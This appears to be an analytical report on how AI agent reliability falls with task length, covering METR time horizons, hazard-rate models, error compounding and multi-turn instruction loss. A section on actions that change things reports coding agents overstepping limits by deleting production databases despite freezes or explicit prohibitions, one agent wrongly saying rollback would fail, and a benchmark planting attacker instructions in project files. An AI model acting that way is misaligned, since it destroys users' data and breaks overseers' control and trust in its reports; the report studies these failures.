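METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows three of these horizons and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

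| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because few tasks were hard enough to challenge the newer models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the others. METR warned that the set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

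METR addressed this on November 20, 2026 with a new task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that measuring these capabilities has also become more difficult. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025. The January revision put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months.

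Most human times in the new set are also estimates. Progress is less clear on work that a program can't score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The doubling time is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis of the earlier tasks with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the rate of growth unchanged. Errors that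 affect only long tasks would distort the trend more. Cheating may be one source of such errors. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. The models found 30-minute tasks barely harder than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

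A 50% success rate is too low for most practical uses. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which it finds grow at about the same rate as the 50% ones. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

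### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to the others. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, given that it has not failed already, with minutes measured in human working time. This chance is the hazard rate, λ. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

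S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t / T₅₀), where T₅₀ = ln 2 / λ

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls the 50% horizon T₅₀ the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent can therefore have a horizon of one day but not two, even if the second day's work is no harder than the first.

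Ord's model is the compounding argument without a fixed step size. If a step takes d minutes of human time, its success probability is p = e^(−λd). A task of t minutes has n = t/d steps, so its success probability is pⁿ = e^(−λt), which does not depend on d. An hour's work has the same chance of success whether we count it as one task, six ten-minute tasks, or one 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks.

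The horizon at any other success rate s follows from the same logarithms as before:

Tₛ = T₅₀ × ln s / ln 0.5

The table also shows how much later than the 50% horizon each of the other horizons would reach the same length if they all kept doubling at a constant rate. Ord used the seven-month doubling time.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
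|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 66 months | 34 months |
| 99.99% | about 1/7,000 | 89 months | 46 months |

Beyond 99%, each further nine divides the horizon by ten. At the faster rate of progress, that is about a year's wait.

Ord found that this curve, which has one adjustable number instead of two, fitted METR's results for six agents roughly as well as METR's own curve, but he did not test the fit formally. The original estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. That is fairly close to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. The ratio for GPT-5 was 0.18, a worse match.

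The choice of curve matters more at high success rates, where there is little data. Extending METR's curve for GPT-5 gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, while Ord's model gives two minutes, and both figures are predictions rather than measurements.

People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than the constant-hazard model predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The model would put their success rate near 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. But the result could also come from pooling people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early, so those who succeed on long tasks are mostly the stronger ones, and the pooled curve flattens even if each person has a constant hazard rate. The same can happen with an agent when some tasks are harder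 per minute than others.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Ord presented this as a suggestion about one set of tasks, and has since changed position on the constant hazard rate.

### What the model would imply for GPT-6 Astra

If "about a working week" means 40 hours, the model gives these horizons for GPT-6 Astra. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements of the agent.

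| Success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.99% | 21 seconds |

An agent that can finish a 40-hour week's work half the time would be 99% reliable only on jobs of about half an hour. If the 40-hour figure were off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the job length for 99% reliability could be anywhere from 15 to 80 minutes.

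These figures probably overstate reliability on work unlike METR's tasks. On ShellBench's everyday office tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts. A model with a half-life of 40 hours would have that success rate on tasks that take a person 27 hours, but an office task such as reconciling a set of expenses takes less time than that.

Data from inside AI companies point the same way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, using figures the companies published about their own research work, as Faisal reports. Extrapolations from METR's chart for comparable models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some tasks that staff give agents may be impossible, which would lower the companies' figures, and real requests are messier than tasks with an automatic test. To find out how often an agent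 would refund the right amount, an airline would have to test it on refunds.

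## Tests of the compounding argument

The compounding argument gives a success rate of pⁿ by assuming that the error rate per step stays constant, the steps are independent and the agent doesn't repair its mistakes. Since 2025, researchers have tested all three assumptions, mostly on artificial tasks in which a program can check every step. Each assumption fails in some of these tests, making long tasks harder than pⁿ implies in some cases and easier in others.

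### Whether the error rate stays constant

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary in which every word has a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total. If the total is 40 and the next word is "apple", whose number is 17, the model should write 57.

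The researchers tested open-weight models from 2025 on this task and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, far above the first-turn rate.

A wrong total makes every later total wrong, so the researchers also scored each update separately. If the model writes 47 instead of 57 and then correctly adds 5 to get 52, the second update counts as correct. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the runs went on.

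Different parts of the same run can behave differently, as Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The model processed 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to update a counter, add two numbers, copy a code and flag any code it had seen before. These are the results over 20 runs, as error rates per step before the first error of that kind:

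| Part of the task | Before step 200 | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the counter | 0 | 0 |
| Adding the numbers and copying the code | about 0.4% | about 0.4% |
| Recognising repeated codes | 0.19% | 1.1% |

The middle row looks constant, although the data can't exclude a moderate rise. The bottom row rises about sixfold. The extra errors involved codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only come up late in a run, and new codes that the model wrongly took for old ones. The model didn't get worse on codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. An airline's agent might have the same difficulty if it had to remember which of 300 passengers it had already paid.

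### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the falling accuracy in their task. Each step might get harder as the history grew, regardless of what the history contained, or the model's earlier mistakes might make further mistakes more likely. They called the second effect self-conditioning.

To separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of the errors in it, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose how many were wrong. When the whole history was correct, any drop in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from its length. When they kept the length the same and planted more errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, which is evidence for self-conditioning, where a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely.

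Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones, but they did not handle errors in those histories any better. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. This may be because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context. The same ability lets it learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and a history full of mistakes in effect gives it bad examples.

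The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history was all correct or all wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. Their reasoning also did not refer back to those answers, so the old errors may have had less influence.

Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, can't cause the first error in a run. It therefore doesn't explain why agents fail to complete long tasks perfectly, because the chance of a perfect run depends on the error rate at each step *given that all earlier steps were right*. It affects what happens after the first error, which matters when an agent could still recover or when part of the work has value by itself. For example, if an airline's agent refunds one passenger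 the wrong amount, self-conditioning could result in fifty wrong refunds instead of one.

More realistic tasks show some sign of this. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimated that this occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the online shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. One shopping agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates rely on manual judgement, and an agent can also repeat itself for other reasons, such as when it can't find an alternative.

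### Context length as a cause of error

A longer context can cause errors even if everything in it is true. Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter, which had made no errors in 8,000 steps, then failed in all 20 runs, while the error rate for adding and copying hardly changed. When Serval instead listed the codes the model had already seen, the model recognised repeats better, but the counter again failed in every run. A developer who adds information to help with one part of a task may therefore break another part that worked.

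Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether a harness should keep the history short. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues showed the model only its most recent turns, and it did better the fewer turns it saw. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the model saw the full history, and by about 50% when it saw a shortened history with a carried-over state.

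The tasks may explain the difference. A running sum requires only the latest total, so the model loses nothing useful when older turns disappear. Mittal thinks the shortened history removed the model's record of its own reasoning, which it still needed. He concludes that errors come from the number of steps, not the length of the context. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because shortening the history changed both how much text the model had to process and what information it had.

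### Whether the steps are independent

Suppose two steps each succeed 90% of the time. If they are independent, both succeed in 81% of runs. If they always fail together, for example because the agent misread an instruction, both succeed in 90% of runs. When errors cluster, more runs are free of errors than if the same average error rate applied to each step independently.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested whether independent errors could explain how accuracy falls with length. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers and reversing lists. A formula that assumes independent errors did not fit the results well.

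Their alternative starts from attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. If the model's attention is slightly off, the same small inaccuracy affects every similar token it processes. These inaccuracies add up as the task gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, the predicted accuracy is

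a = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The parameter r represents the amount of noise, and q the number of plausible wrong directions. With q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²)). The table compares this curve with pⁿ, with both set to 50% at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant, independent errors | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
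| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

On the second curve, a model succeeds at almost all short tasks, but its success rate drops abruptly as tasks get longer. On very long tasks, it still succeeds slightly more often than it would with a constant error rate. A test that stopped at 25 steps would show almost no sign of the failures at 100 steps.

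The new formula fitted most of the data closely, though it overestimated accuracy in some cases and failed completely on one problem. The fit doesn't show that the small inaccuracies are correlated, because a version without that assumption fitted about as well. Raju and Netrapalli preferred the version with correlated inaccuracies because its value of q was easier to interpret.

### Whether agents repair their mistakes

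Serval directly tested whether the model would correct an error by changing one number in its history. At about step 100, Serval raised the counter in the model's latest answer by ten, so the history jumped from, say, 100 to 111. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, although the jump was visible. In another 20 runs, each later message included the last correct count. All 20 returned to the right number, usually after one step.

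Asking a model to check itself helped less. Sinha and colleagues told models to recalculate the whole sum before each new turn. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks soon filled their context windows and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Mittal also found that runs rarely recovered after their first error, which typically came about a third of the way through.

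All of this supports the premise that errors go unrepaired, but in these tasks the model gets no outside signal that anything is wrong. Agents often do get such signals, like the timeout message that let Kimi K3 recover from its stuck image editor. If an agent repaired 90% of its errors before they did any harm, an error rate of 1% per step would have the same effect as a rate of 0.1%, and the agent's success rate on 100-step tasks would rise from 37% to 90%.

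So the premise is more accurate for errors that produce no such signal. If an agent refunds $240 instead of $210, it may treat $240 as correct in every later step.

### Studies that disagree about the shape of the decline

Other researchers have measured success at several task lengths and compared the decline with pⁿ. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. Average success with a plain ReAct loop fell with length and then levelled off:

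| Time a person would need | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than pⁿ. They assume that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones and long tasks four times as long. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so pⁿ would give a success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33% on long tasks, but the actual rate was 22.2%.

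The other models' results don't support such a general conclusion. With the same assumed lengths, the success rates of six of the ten models fell faster than pⁿ on medium tasks, one of them only slightly, but only two did on long tasks. The assumed lengths are also doubtful. A long task takes a person at least 30 minutes and a short one at most 5 minutes, so long tasks are at least six times as long when measured by human time. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of short tasks, so pⁿ would give at most 64% on long tasks. It succeeded on 84.8%, so by this measure its success rate fell more slowly than pⁿ.

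Neither ratio reflects how many steps an agent takes. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. This may be why the average partial-credit score for programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for documents fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

Mittal varied the number of steps directly, from 2 to 32, and found that pⁿ described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Three of the four tasks involved following instructions, such as updating account balances. In the fourth, the model used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, and the decline was often much steeper. On that task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 steps but only 13% with 16, where a constant error rate would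 predict 76%. The published percentages are rough, as they are consistent with about 15 runs each, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. These averages include steps taken after the first error, when the run had already failed, so the drop conflicts less with the good fit of pⁿ than it seems to.

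The same paper shows that an average error rate can be misleading. Mittal reports an average success rate of 61% per step and projects that 42% of eight-step tasks would succeed, yet 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a similar one. If half the tasks succeeded at every step and the other half succeeded at only 22% of steps, the average would be 61%, and about half of all eight-step tasks would still succeed.

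### A hazard rate that seems to fall

METR's data on agents and human working time suggest yet another pattern, in which an agent's hazard rate falls during a task. Ord first proposed that the rate is constant, but withdrew that view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton.

Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k, to Ord's model. If T₅₀ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve is

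S(t) = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)ᵏ)

The hazard rate is constant when k = 1, falls during a task when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply.

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T₅₀ | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T₅₀ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
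| Twice T₅₀ | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times T₅₀ | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Among agents with the same 50% horizon, those with a lower k succeed more often on tasks longer than that horizon and less often on shorter ones. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant hazard rate (k = 1) but only about two minutes with k = 0.6.

It is unclear from the data which curve is right. METR's own curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord therefore considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

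### Why the curve can't show how risk changes

A curve of success against task length can seem to show a falling hazard even when the risk within each task is constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 60% chance.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
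|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34% | 14% |

Runs on hard tasks mostly fail early, so the last two columns alone could wrongly suggest that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Similarly, weaker testers may have mostly failed early in METR's pooled human results.

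Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. A mixture of constant hazard rates can produce any curve of METR's form in which the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and so can a mixture of rising hazard rates. Measuring such a curve more precisely therefore can't show whether risk falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether tasks differ in difficulty. In the example, the chance that two runs of a two-hour task both succeed is (0.81² + 0.16²) / 2 = 34%. If all two-hour tasks were equally hard, it would be only 0.485² = 24%. The 34% figure also equals the single-run success rate on four-hour tasks, as expected when the hazard within each task is constant.

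Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, which include several runs of each task, and none of the main analyses found a falling hazard. In METR's older data, the five strongest models all showed a rising hazard. This held when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, to exclude agreement caused by a fault affecting a whole batch. In the newer data, only three of the five models with enough such runs showed a rise. On tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, none of ten models showed a rise. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore weaker than the evidence against inferring a falling hazard from the curve.

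### The same steps in a longer task

Even with repeated runs, researchers can infer how risk changes during a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps done as a complete task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. If the first two hours of a four-hour job are harder than a separate two-hour job, comparing the two doesn't isolate the risk of hours three and four. Researchers usually can't detect such a difference from data that record only whether a run succeeded.

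Zhao tested the assumption with chains of arithmetic. The model was given a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. If the current number is 2 and the entries are 3 and 1, the next number is 7. Each of the 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, attempted each version eight times.

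The first model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when it had 48, although the arithmetic in those 24 steps was the same. Of the 100 chains, the model did worse on the longer version of 65, better on 17 and the same on 18. In three more comparisons with new chains, accuracy dropped by 10 to 14 percentage points. Chains of 24 steps were too easy for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, so Zhao used chains of 48 and 96. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer chains.

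Further versions of the task separated the possible causes. One version gave the model long lists but asked for only the first half of the results. Zhao had to add a sentence to the prompt to ask for this, so the wording counts as a separate possible cause.

| Change | Points lost, Qwen3-8B | Points lost, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for twice as many results | 1.3 | 11.4 |
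| Extra sentence | −3.3 (a gain) | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, only the effect of the longer lists is clearly distinguishable from zero. The longer lists added just 144 tokens, far fewer than researchers usually mean by a long context. The model may have had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list, or its longer reasoning may have given it more chances to make a mistake, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

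The risk of error per step also rose during a run. If the second half of a 48-step chain were no riskier than the first, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points below that square on average. But the later steps were not harder in themselves, because when Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, the error rate returned to roughly that of a short task.

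For an airline, this means a test on short lists may not predict performance on long ones. An agent that refunds 24 passengers without a mistake might make mistakes with the same 24 if they came first in a list of 300.

### From toy tasks to current agents

A toy task can show that a premise isn't always true, since one clear counterexample is enough. It can also separate causes that occur together in real work. For example, Sinha and colleagues varied the errors in a history without changing its length. But a toy task can't show how large the same effect would be for an agent that repairs software or issues refunds.

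One reason is the models tested. Mittal's strongest were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, and the proprietary ones were small systems such as GPT-4o-mini. None succeeded on more than a third of the 16-step tool tasks. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which would be practically impossible at such error rates. Even 2025 models differed greatly from one another. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

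Newer models may still show some of the effects found in older ones, though. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, but both of Zhao's models reasoned before answering and still did worse on the longer chains.

Toy tasks also prevent agents from working as they normally would. The models in these arithmetic tests had to do the sums themselves, while an agent with a command line could write a short script and get every sum right. But the tests also leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as unclear requests, websites that change and plans that turn out to be wrong.

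*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on more realistic tasks. It collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The number of steps at which agents broke down differed widely between these settings. A robot agent might reliably move one block but fail completely at a task with three such moves, while web agents coped with similar numbers of steps. Compounding alone can't explain the robot's failure, since even 90% success per move would give 73% over three moves.

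As tasks got longer, a growing share of failures came from planning and memory, such as forgetting a condition the user had set. An AI judge classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs. If the kinds of error change with length, a single error rate measured on short tasks will miss some of them. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,547 papers lists whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open problem.

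To get better evidence from real agents, Zhao suggests that benchmarks could record whether a run is still correct at fixed points, and include tasks of different lengths that begin identically. An airline could do this with its own refunds by checking the same first 50 payments on a list of 50 passengers and on a list of 300.

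## Difficulties that a single answer does not have

An agent would be harder to make reliable than a chatbot even if all its tasks were short. Its actions have effects, its instructions are often incomplete when it starts, and it has to decide when the job is done. Afterwards, someone may have to work out what it did.

### Actions that change things

Some of an agent's mistakes are as hard to reverse as cancelling the wrong flight, and far more costly.

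In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that a freeze was supposed to prevent changes to it. The agent then told Lemkin that the rollback function would not work, but he recovered the data. Asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty query results. A model generates such an explanation after the event, like any other text, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

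In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It did so with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it met a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

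Such incidents still happen with newer models. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person watching the screen could have saved only some of the files.

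News stories can't show how often this happens, because they leave out the runs in which an agent deletes nothing. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 programming tasks, each with a built-in hazard. In some tasks, a project file contained an attacker's instructions. Others had no attacker, but one way of doing the job was dangerous, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the rest, a warning somewhere in the project indicated that an ordinary request was unsafe. Even the best model committed a harmful violation in more than 54% of runs. An ordinary user would see a much lower rate, since most real tasks contain no such hazard.

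Tests of single answers can miss this weakness. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Hu and colleagues measured unsafe rates of 0.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for GPT-5.4. But refusing a harmful request is a different skill from noticing that a reasonable request is dangerous in a particular project, such as a request to reset a database, which may be routine during development but disastrous in production.

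Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, an unrelated work with the same name, asked which steps matter most to an agent's success. They compared runs on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks with successful reference runs, and counted how many extra or missing actions each run had. They separated actions that change something, such as a cancellation, from actions that only gather information. Then they fitted a logistic regression:

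ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β_w d_w + β_r d_r

Here P is the probability of success, d_w is the difference in the number of state-changing actions, and d_r is the difference in the number of other actions. Each extra or missing action multiplies the odds of success by e^β. These are the resulting reductions in the odds:

| Model | Airline, state-changing action | Airline, other action | Shop, state-changing action | Shop, other action |
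|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

Suppose Qwen3 has an 80% chance of completing an airline task. One extra or missing state-changing action lowers that chance to 26%, while one extra or missing lookup lowers it to 78%. State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps.

This result is partly due to how τ-bench scores a run. It checks the final database, so an unwanted cancellation nearly always causes failure, while an unneeded lookup alone can't. The regression also counts actions without checking their arguments, so an agent that cancelled the wrong flight instead of the right one would show no deviation. An experiment by Cuadron and colleagues gives more direct evidence. When they had a simulated customer confirm each state-changing action before the agent took it, Qwen3's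 success rate on a corrected version of the airline tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.7%.

A test that checks only the final answer can miss damage. *UndoBench* (2026) distinguishes the request an agent sends, the lasting change the remote system makes, and the result the task called for. An agent that charges a customer twice by repeating a payment after a timeout may still pass a final-answer test, while one that stops safely may fail it.

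Weak safeguards around the agent explain why its mistake at PocketOS did so much damage, but not why it made the mistake. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, put more blame on the surrounding systems than on the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's interface let one call delete a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens carried broad permissions. A careless programmer with the same token could have done the same damage. However, a fixed script for routine work in staging would not have made this mistake, because nobody would have written a step that deletes a volume to fix a credential mismatch.

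### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People leave out details when they ask for something. When Cuadron and colleagues rechecked τ-bench, they found that 31 of its 50 airline instructions and 53 of its 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail. In one case, a customer wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the benchmark accepted only one. Researchers wrote these instructions for a test, and customers in a hurry are unlikely to be more careful.

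A model that answers once makes at most one set of guesses about the missing details. In a conversation, each guess becomes part of the history and may affect how the model interprets later messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One instruction was to make a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. In the divided version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then names the artists one at a time, and finally says how long each should play.

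The researchers prepared 90 to 120 such instructions for each of six kinds of task, including writing code, solving arithmetic problems and writing tool calls. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. As a control, the models also received all the pieces at once as a list. These are the scores of four models on writing tool calls:

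| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |
| o3 | 89.8% | 91.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |

Across all tasks and models, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time. With the pieces in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording caused little of the drop. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations, where a model could try an answer after every message and get credit for the best one.

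Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs scored only 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to propose a full solution too early, assume the missing details, and keep that solution when later messages contradicted it. Even at temperature zero, the gap was about 30 points.

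The drop has since shrunk slightly. The team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, as The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation. They point out that the simulated users never correct a wrong assumption, as a real person might. They also argue that an early guess is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, and that larger models or better training alone can't solve the problem, because a vague message doesn't contain the information needed to interpret it. But missing information can't explain the whole drop. Although the first message lacks that information, the conversation contains every piece by the last message, and the same models did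 well when they got those pieces in a list.

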